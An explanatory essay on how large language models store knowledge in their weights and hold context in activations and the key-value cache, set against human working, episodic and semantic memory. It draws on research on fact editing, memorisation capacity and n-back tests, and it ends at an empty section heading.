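# Do large language models separate stored knowledge from working memory, and how do they compare with the brain?

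## What would it mean for a language model to separate knowledge from working memory?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a model answers a question, the information can come from what training left in the network or from the text it has been given. It can name the capital of France from its training, but if a user pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give, the answer comes from the lease. Psychologists draw a similar line in people between long-term memory and working memory, the small store that keeps a phone number available while someone dials it.

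Critics make two opposite complaints about how language models separate stored knowledge from working memory. Some say that the knowledge is mixed in with the parts of the model that do the thinking. Others say that the two kinds of memory are too separate, because nothing in a document the model is given, such as a lease, ever becomes part of what it has learned.

### Tokens, weights and activations

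Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The network transforms these vectors layer by layer and then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including what it has written so far.

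A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights (or parameters) are the multipliers that determine how the network turns input into output. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. Activations are the temporary, intermediate results the network computes, and they differ with every input.

Training sets the weights. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, write the usual objective as

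max over θ of Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t, and the sum runs over every position in every document of a very large collection. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually came next. A model predicts the word after "The capital of France is" better if its weights hold the answer in some form, so training on trillions of tokens leaves many facts in the weights. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or work through problems, also changes the weights.

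Then the developer freezes the weights and puts the model to use. The model can still learn, in a sense. If a prompt gives it three words in an invented code with their translations, it may well translate a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, because only the context has changed, as opposed to in-weight learning, which changes the weights.

### Attention and the key-value cache

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Both parts contain weights, but only attention gives a token access to the tokens before it.

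Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out how attention works. For each new token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices and so obtains three new vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It adds the key to a matrix K, which already holds the keys of all earlier tokens, and the value to a matching matrix V. The output for the new token is then

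y = V softmax(Kᵀq)

The formula reads from the inside out. Kᵀq compares the query with every key and produces one score per token in the context. Softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between them. Multiplying by V gives an average of all the values, in which each value counts according to its share. (Working models also scale the scores down before the softmax step, and run many such "heads" side by side in each layer.)

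Suppose the context has three tokens, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e to each score, which gives about 7.4, 1 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The first token's share is about 79%, and the other two get just under 11% each. The output is therefore mostly the first token's value, with a small contribution from each of the others.

K and V together make up the key-value cache. It grows by one key and one value per layer and head with every token, so doubling the length of a text doubles the cache. Attention also compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so its total computation rises with the square of the length. Irie and Gershman note that practical systems therefore set a maximum length, the context window, and discard what falls outside it. The cache doesn't persist after the context ends, so the next conversation starts with an empty one.

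Some models instead use a recurrent design, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token. "Working state" can refer to whatever a model carries temporarily, whether a cache or a recurrent state.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part of OpenAI in its early years, compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of its cache to working memory. He made the comparison in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model's answer to a question about a book is often roughly right, but it gets much better when the model is given the full chapter. Karpathy attributed this to compression, since training squeezes trillions of tokens into a few billion weights, whereas the cache keeps separate entries for each token.

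Still, the model uses weight matrices to compute every key and value in the cache, so the cache holds the text the model has just read in a form that training determined, rather than as a plain copy.

### Kinds of human memory, and where the brain keeps them

In psychology, working memory is the ability to hold information for several seconds and do something with it, such as adding 47 and 38 without paper. Its best-known property is that it holds a handful of items at most.

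Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as last night's dinner and who was there. It keeps the occasion together with what happened.

Semantic memory is general knowledge that isn't tied to the experience of learning it. For example, most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it.

The hippocampus is a small structure deep in each side of the brain. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rapidly recording the day's specific experiences and holding them for a time. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) reports that patients with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides often cannot remember events from one moment to the next, but lose only some of their older memories, and the oldest survive best.

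The neocortex is the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain. Behrouz and colleagues describe it as a vast long-term store that learns slowly and suits general rules and semantic knowledge. On this account, the hippocampus and neocortex exchange information during deep sleep, and recent experiences gradually become lasting knowledge, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. The theory of complementary learning systems explains why a brain might need both a fast learner and a slow one.

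*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI systems, compares a model's weights to abstract long-term memory and its context window, with the cache, to working memory. Episodic memory is harder to place, because an ordinary model has no trace of last week's conversation in either store. Karpathy compared the transformer to cortical tissue, then asked Patel, "But where's the hippocampus?", and had no obvious answer.

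The match is loose in other ways too. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do, partly because their long-term memory for training examples and their short-term memory are both stronger than ours. In their survey *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) borrow the psychological terms but warn that the terms are no evidence that a model's memory works as a person's does. That caution seems right, since calling the cache "working memory" is useful for asking what the cache can do but misleading if we assume the answer from the name.

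### Two opposed complaints

One complaint about language models is that they keep their knowledge and their thinking in the same place. *Digital Metabolism* (January 2026) argues that a single network has to act as both a compute engine and a knowledge base, so capacity that could have gone to reasoning goes to memorising facts such as that Paris is the capital of France.

Interference is perhaps a more serious worry than wasted capacity, which developers can always offset by building a bigger network. Han, Pari and colleagues suspect that next-token training ties reasoning to the particular material from which a model learned it. For example, a model trained on strings like 5+3=8 and 2+1=3 can reduce its errors without learning to add, by learning that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number.

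To test how well reasoning transfers to unfamiliar languages, researchers gave models simple tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages. One has only eight commands, and programs in the other run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompts contained the full rules and worked examples. Most of the models, all from 2024, failed most of the tasks, although the same tasks are easy in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct solutions), did far better than the rest at printing and copying in the eight-command language, but hardly better at sorting. Since o1 keeps knowledge and reasoning in one set of weights, as the other models do, much of the weakness may come from how developers train models rather than from the shared weights.

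Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that whether a language model can use a fact can depend on the task. A database stores a fact in one entry, and every query about the fact reads that entry. In the language models they studied, different tasks that required the same fact relied on distinct subsets of the weights, and during training a fact often became available for one task but not for another.

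Karpathy told Patel that training on the internet does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it develops the circuits that make it intelligent. He thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back and would like to strip much of it out, leaving a "cognitive core". Liang and colleagues would presumably be more cautious, because they say that compressing a vast body of text into weights lays the foundation for logical reasoning. If they are right, it may be hard to remove the facts without weakening the reasoning, since the model developed its reasoning partly by learning them.

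The opposite complaint is that language models keep knowledge and working memory too far apart. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Just as the patient has only the distant past and the immediate present, the model has only what it learned before training ended and what is in its context window. Information in the context never reaches the feed-forward weights, which the paper regards as the model's long-term memory.

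They express the same point in terms of how often each part of the network updates. The contents of attention change with every token, which they treat as an infinite frequency, while the feed-forward weights never change in use and so have a frequency of zero. They argue that the brain works at many speeds in between.

Developers can train a model further on new material, but this is expensive, and repeated updates tend to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static.

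Many chatbots seem to remember their users, usually because a separate program saves notes from earlier conversations and puts the relevant ones back into the context. The product therefore has a memory, even though the network inside it hasn't changed.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, contrasted this arrangement with human memory in *What is agent memory?* (2026), a commentary on an article about such note-keeping systems. He wrote that human weights are never frozen and that "the model is the memory". In his view, the brain has no separate store to read from and write to; people have one only in the outside world, in sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks.

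Downes presents this short remark as an opinion. He sees the brain as a single network that never stops learning, whereas Behrouz and colleagues see a fast store and a slow store with information passing between them. Amnesic patients are evidence against the strongest reading of Downes's view, since damage to one structure can largely stop new memories from forming while sparing most old ones. This evidence doesn't affect his point about freezing, because a healthy hippocampus and a healthy neocortex both keep changing throughout life. Appealing to how the brain works therefore settles little unless one specifies which feature of the brain is meant.

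The complaints that language models tangle knowledge with reasoning and that they have amnesia are compatible, because they concern different boundaries. The first concerns the boundary between knowledge and reasoning, which are both in the weights, while the second concerns the boundary between the weights and the context. A model could have both faults at once, and fixing one might not affect the other.

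### Four senses of separation

"Separate" therefore needs splitting up. It has at least four senses in this debate, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

In one sense, knowledge and working memory are separate if they are stored in different kinds of numbers, with knowledge in the weights and working memory in the activations. Suppose a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit. The name enters the model's cache of activations, while the fact that dogs are mammals was already in the weights. Clearing the cache removes the name but not the fact. The distinction is less clear-cut in designs with what Irie and Gershman call fast weights, a matrix that acts like connection weights but changes with each input and serves as short-term memory.

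Separation can mean independent control, where a model can use or override one source without interference from the other. For example, Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so a model asked to write Python as if numbering began at 1 has to follow one line in the prompt over a strongly learned pattern. Han, Pari and colleagues report that many models went on counting from 0. Karpathy had a similar problem while building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for coordinating several processors, and the coding models of the day kept trying to restore the standard one, even with his code in the context. A test of independent control should also cover the reverse case, where stored knowledge has to survive a false context. For instance, a model given a document that wrongly places Paris in Spain should be able to report what the document says and still give the right country when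 asked. Keeping the two sources in different places does not guarantee independent control, because they can still compete to determine the answer.

Stored knowledge is separate from skill if someone can remove or replace facts without harming the model's ability to reason. To test this, one could delete a set of facts about geography and check that the model still does algebra and draws correct inferences from a map in the prompt. Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core assumes that this can work. Han, Pari and colleagues prefer to build the separation in from the start, with a reasoning network that operates on a small context window and learns to read from and write to an external memory bank. The findings of Elhelo and colleagues suggest one way a deletion could seem to succeed without fully removing a fact. If different tasks use different weights for the same fact, a model might fail to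 name the capital of France when asked directly but still rely on that fact in other tasks.

Transfer, in this sense, is a route from temporary to lasting memory. A system has such a route if something it picks up today can become stored knowledge that it uses next month, when the original context is gone. *Language Models Need Sleep* proposes one. At intervals the model stops taking in new material and distils what its fast-changing parts have picked up into newly activated weights in slower parts. It then trains on examples that it generates itself. Transfer is a connection between stores rather than a division, but it belongs on the list because people who say that language models have amnesia are objecting to the lack of it.

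A system can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a spreadsheet might have the tax rate typed directly into two hundred formulas. The saved file on the disk and the working copy in the computer's memory are different carriers, and saving transfers changes from the working copy to the file. But nobody can delete the tax rate without breaking the formulas, or try out a different rate for an afternoon without editing them all. The amnesic patient has nearly the reverse problem. He can follow what someone is telling him and draw on what he learned as a young man, but the next day he cannot draw on the conversation.

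## How do the weights store knowledge?

A transformer stores facts in its weights, the matrices of numbers that training produces. A matrix can hold many facts without a separate place for each, because each fact is spread across many weights that also help store other facts. Researchers call this distributed storage.

Suppose a network with only two weights has to store two house numbers, 5 for Ada and 10 for Ben. Each name has a key made of two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) for Ada and (0.8, −0.6) for Ben. To look someone up, the network multiplies the first weight by the first number in the key and the second weight by the second, then adds the results. If the weights are 11 and −2, Ada's key gives 6.6 − 1.6 = 5 and Ben's gives 8.8 + 1.2 = 10. Each lookup uses both weights, so each weight helps store both house numbers.

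Now Ada moves to number 7. Changing both weights, to 12.2 and −0.4, gives her new address and still gives 10 for Ben, because his key is at right angles to hers. Cleo's key, (1, 0), is not at right angles to Ada's, so the network's answer for Cleo changes from 11 to 12.2. With two weights, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. A real model has thousands of dimensions but far more facts than that, so many of its keys overlap a little, and changing one fact can change the answers for others.

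### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that each layer works as a memory of roughly this kind. Apart from some constants, it computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the vector for one token, and each row of K is a key. The product x·Kᵀ compares the token with each key and gives a score. In the simplest case, f replaces negative scores with zero. V holds one value for each key, and the layer multiplies each value by its score and adds the results. If three keys score 3, 0.5 and −2, the output is three times the first value plus half the second, and the third contributes nothing.

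The formula is nearly the same as the one for attention, without the softmax. The important difference is in what the letters stand for. In attention, K and V are the cache, which the model builds from the current text, but in a feed-forward layer they are weights, which training has fixed. (There is also a proof that trained layers are equivalent to attention over past training inputs, which bears on how sharp this difference is.)

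To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, which has 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to subject matter, such as television series. One key in the fifth layer responded both to text ending in "press" and to text about the news media.

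The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's most favoured word matched the next word in its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but most values had no such simple interpretation.

A layer's output usually depended on many pairs together. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the pairs in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every pair in it. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or very short inputs, which a single pair may be able to handle alone.

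The model in that study was small even for its time, but researchers still use the key-value account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these pairs, which are already part of a model, with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into meaningful parts. It reports that the pairs are nearly as interpretable.

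### How a model gets from "Beats Music" to "Apple"

A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time, so it can't combine a subject with a question about it unless attention brings the two together. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked parts of the computation and measured how the results changed.

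The process starts at the last token of the subject, here "Music". Over the early layers, the feed-forward parts add to its vector until it carries many associations. For example, when the researchers converted GPT-2 XL's vector for "Iron Man" into words at layer 40, the top results included Marvel, Ultron, armor, Tony and Stark. Switching off ten successive feed-forward layers early in the network reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

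Attention then carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. In the upper layers, the final token attends to the subject and picks out the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking this step lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. On average, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th among the words in the subject's vector, but it came first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it, so attention does more than copy the strongest association.

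In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced the final answer as its top word for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. In about 30% of the extractions, an attention head also stored the link between subject and answer in its own weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models without any feed-forward layers. With enough repetition, these models stored as much knowledge per weight as models that had those layers. Feed-forward layers may hold most of a normal model's facts, but a transformer can evidently store facts without them.

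### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find the layers that supply a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the last run, they add the noise again but restore one clean activation. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, that activation carried information about the fact.

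In a test of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring only the feed-forward contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and they tested this by rewriting facts there. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix in a feed-forward layer, W, as a larger version of the house-number store. For the key k\*, it uses the vector that the layer computes internally for the subject, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer,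 and replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the layer's keys usually vary together. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* makes the top and bottom of the fraction cancel, which leaves Wk\* + v\* − Wk\* = v\*, the value they wanted. The edit also changes the outputs for other keys, but only slightly for keys that have little in common with k\*. It generally changes every number in the matrix, which in GPT-2 XL means about ten million weights for one fact.

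The researchers edited 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one every time with the original wording, and 96.4% of the time with other wordings. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary training on the new fact, applied to one layer, changed the fact just as reliably but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

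*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to where editing it would work. ROME edits layer 6 by default, but tracing placed many facts well outside the middle layers, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If editing works because it changes the layer where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers.

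The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, even though only some of them do. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that training put it there. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the information appears during a normal run, which is a different question from where an edit can succeed.

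GPT-2 XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, and Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for larger models. More recent findings are mixed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hong and colleagues that stronger models develop more specialised parameter vectors for facts, which suggests that storage becomes somewhat more local as models improve. But Elhelo, Globerson and Geva found that different tasks use different weights for the same fact, which suggests that a fact isn't stored in one place. Both could be true if each vector specialises but several vectors lead to the same fact. The broad claim that feed-forward layers supply many facts has held up better than the idea that each fact has a single location.

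### How much fits into a weight?

Even if facts share weights, researchers can measure how much knowledge a whole model holds. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Specifying a birth date chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They chose these details at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another, and each person's details contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on biographies of up to 20 million people, then calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models trained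 on each fact 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real training data also contains useless text, which can reduce this capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth. When a special token marked the useful text, capacity fell only by half.

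*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits, with no pattern to learn. The researchers measured how much shorter a string's encoding became with the model's help, and counted the difference as memorised. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision therefore added only about 9%.

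*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a variant of this experiment with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things:

| Experiment | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | About 2 (1 with fewer exposures) |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
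| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

Morris and colleagues count everything a model can reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count what their models learn about how the biographies are phrased. After some further training, their models could also use the facts to answer questions, which is harder than reciting them. A model trained on random labels probably uses much of its capacity to tell the inputs apart, which isn't counted. The amount of training also matters, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows. All of these figures measure what particular models stored after training, and better training might raise them.

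At 2 bits per parameter, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight weights, yet the ROME edit altered ten million weights to change one fact. These figures are consistent because each weight holds a tiny share of a great many facts. Storage can therefore be compact overall even though each fact is spread across many weights.

The capacity experiments used small models, but Li's results suggest that size limits factual knowledge in current models too. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, and tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily each time model size was multiplied, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. In models that activate only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number active at one time, as one would expect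 if the inactive weights store facts.

Newer models did not know measurably more than older ones of the same size. By an estimate that Li cites, however, reasoning has improved relative to size, with the capability a model achieves per parameter doubling about every three and a half months. Li argues that better methods can compress a skill, but that a model cannot deduce that USTC Hackergame, a Chinese student hacking contest, began in 2014, and must store that fact or look it up. This gives some support to attempts to remove facts from models while keeping their skills, though it doesn't show that the two can be fully separated.

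### What happens to the facts that follow?

In July 2024, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Suppose someone edits a model trained before then so that it gives Starmer as the prime minister. Its answer for the governing party should also change to Labour, but its answer for the capital should still be London.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. They built a test from 5,000 edits, with six kinds of question about what should change and what should stay the same. Applied to the new prime minister, the questions might look like this:

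| What the question tests | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister |
| Facts about the new answer | Which party does the UK's prime minister lead? | Labour |
| Reaching the fact from elsewhere | Who leads the government of the country Manchester is in? | Keir Starmer |
| Other names for the subject | Who is Britain's prime minister? | Keir Starmer |
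| Other true answers | Was Winston Churchill ever prime minister? | Yes |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | What is the UK's capital? | London |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the edited fact, but the models then did poorly on most of the six kinds of question. Larger models did better. Edits to subjects that appear often in training text caused more logical errors, perhaps because more of a model's stored knowledge depends on those subjects.

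Some of these failures occur because ROME ties its edit to the key for "United Kingdom". A question that starts from Starmer produces a different key and may not trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits in their models.

An edit can also change facts it shouldn't, as when the edit for Ada's move changed Cleo's address. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes such side effects mainly to correlations between facts in a model's internal vectors. If that is right, distributed storage makes editing hard because a change can fail to update facts that follow from it and can also alter others that should stay the same.

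In Cohen and colleagues' test, putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked best. It still left plenty of room for improvement, but the result suggests that models can reason more easily from a fact in the context than from one edited into the weights.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert tens of thousands of facts. But making many edits, whether together or one after another, readily spreads unintended effects, according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). To address this problem, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026) proposed adjusting an edit together with the facts around it.

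Deleting knowledge from the weights is difficult for similar reasons. In their 2026 survey, Han, Yu and colleagues rate weights and other internal memory as the hardest kind to audit or delete from, and external stores such as databases as the easiest. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to use external memory first and to keep any edits to the weights small. That seems sensible for a fact like the name of a prime minister, because a developer can correct a database entry, check it and undo the change, and the model can read the current name in its context.

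## What holds the current context, and does it behave like human working memory?

When a model needs the prime minister's name from its prompt, it has to keep the name available until it answers. Transformers can hold such information temporarily in three places: the activations within one forward pass, the key-value cache, and the text that the model writes for its own use. These differ in how long they last and in what the model can do with them, which affects how to interpret memory tests borrowed from psychology.

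### Three temporary carriers

During a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, the model keeps a temporary vector for each token that lasts only until the pass ends. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, describes it as the model's working representation of a position in the text.

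The keys and values that each layer computes from the residual stream stay in the cache after the forward pass, but later tokens can use them only at the same layer. At layer 40, a later token can use the layer 40 keys and values of earlier tokens, but not anything computed for those tokens in higher layers, such as layer 60. Information in the cache can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never back down.

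Written text gets around this limit. When a model adding up a bill writes "subtotal 46", the number enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the whole network is available again for the next step. Reasoning models rely heavily on this, writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Text can also outlast the conversation if a program saves it as a note. But each token carries less information than the residual stream can, because a token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary, while the residual stream has thousands of numbers.

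### 320 kilobytes per token

In the interview with Karpathy, Patel compared how much storage a token gets in the cache and in the weights. His example was Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, and in each layer 8 heads store a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece, at 2 bytes per number. With every token in the context, the cache grows by

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

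or 320 kilobytes. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 33 gigabytes, almost a quarter of the space that the weights need.

The weights have to cover far more text. They take up 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, so the storage per training token is

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.07 bits

A token in the context gets about 35 million times as much storage as a token in the training data, since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits. Patel wondered whether this is why models seem most intelligent when they work something out in context. Karpathy more or less agreed, since the gap fits his comparison of the weights to a hazy recollection and the cache to working memory.

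The comparison is useful, but its ratio measures storage used rather than information gained. At most 17 bits are needed to identify any token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, since 17 bits can distinguish 131,072 options. The model computes the whole cache entry from the text and its own weights, so the entry can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. Counting 17 bits per token instead of 2.6 million reduces the context's advantage to about 230 to 1, assuming the weights use every bit of their storage. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the advantage would be about 1,800 to 1.

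Either figure is still large enough to explain why a model answers better when the chapter is in its context. The rest of the 320 kilobytes mostly saves computation by storing intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to recompute for each new token.

### How much can a model hold?

The simplest test of human short-term memory is the digit span, the longest list of digits someone can repeat after hearing it once. People manage about seven. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave this test and several harder ones to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, varying the wording of the prompts. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, and the researchers never found a length at which the models failed.

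| Test | Six models | People (rough estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one three back | 67–85% | 75% |

Reading experiments also suggest that models remember more than people do. Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* discusses studies in which a passage occurs twice in the same text. Models gave the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predicted them less accurately, and they sped up less on the second reading than they would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

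People also struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which require them to hold three animals in mind and work out that the rat did the eating. Models show much less difficulty at the final verb. When researchers reduced the influence of common earlier words, which a reader would probably have forgotten, the models' predictions came closer to human reading times. This is better evidence than the comparison alone because it shows that weakening a model's memory makes it more like a human reader.

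Remembering which items go together is harder than repeating a list. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured this limit as the number of entity-value pairs a model could be given before its recall fell halfway to chance. In 12 small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the limit grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised it by about 77%.

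It is fairly clear that the cache stores far more than human working memory does, and its contents don't fade while the context lasts. De Langis and colleagues tested mostly models from 2024, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to have shorter digit spans.

### Why do models fail at n-back?

In the n-back test, letters appear one at a time, and for each letter the participant says whether it matches the one n places earlier. In a 2-back test with the sequence T, R, T, the second T is a match. Each letter vanishes before the next appears, so participants have to remember the last n letters and keep updating the list.

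The letters stay in a model's context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that tests like this confuse holding information in mind with looking it up. The same objection applies to the digit span, since a person who could see the digits could also easily repeat 50 of them.

The objection is partly right, because these tests can't show how well a model retains something that is no longer in its context. But a model consults keys and values that it computed when it first processed the letters, rather than going back to the letters as a person rereads a page. That is at least somewhat like remembering. It's also puzzling that models make any mistakes if all the letters are available.

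Gong tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The median score fell steeply as N rose, from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Most false alarms came from lures, which are letters that match a position next to the correct one. At 2-back, the models typically reported a match for 79% of lures one place off, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

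The models may make errors because attention lands on the wrong letter, or because it finds the right letter but information about other recent letters interferes with the decision. When the models missed a match at 2-back, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had pointed away from the right position in only 16% of cases. A simple classifier could also tell matches from lures almost perfectly using the models' activations, even though the models' answers barely separated the two.

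Gong then changed the computation directly. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised the median score by only 0.05, whereas removing half the information about which letters were in the other positions raised it by 0.60. With that information reduced, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

The models therefore had the information they needed but failed to use it. Gong notes that this is consistent with accounts of human working memory in which interference between items causes failures, though the models were fairly small and none was very recent.

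### Outdated values in the context

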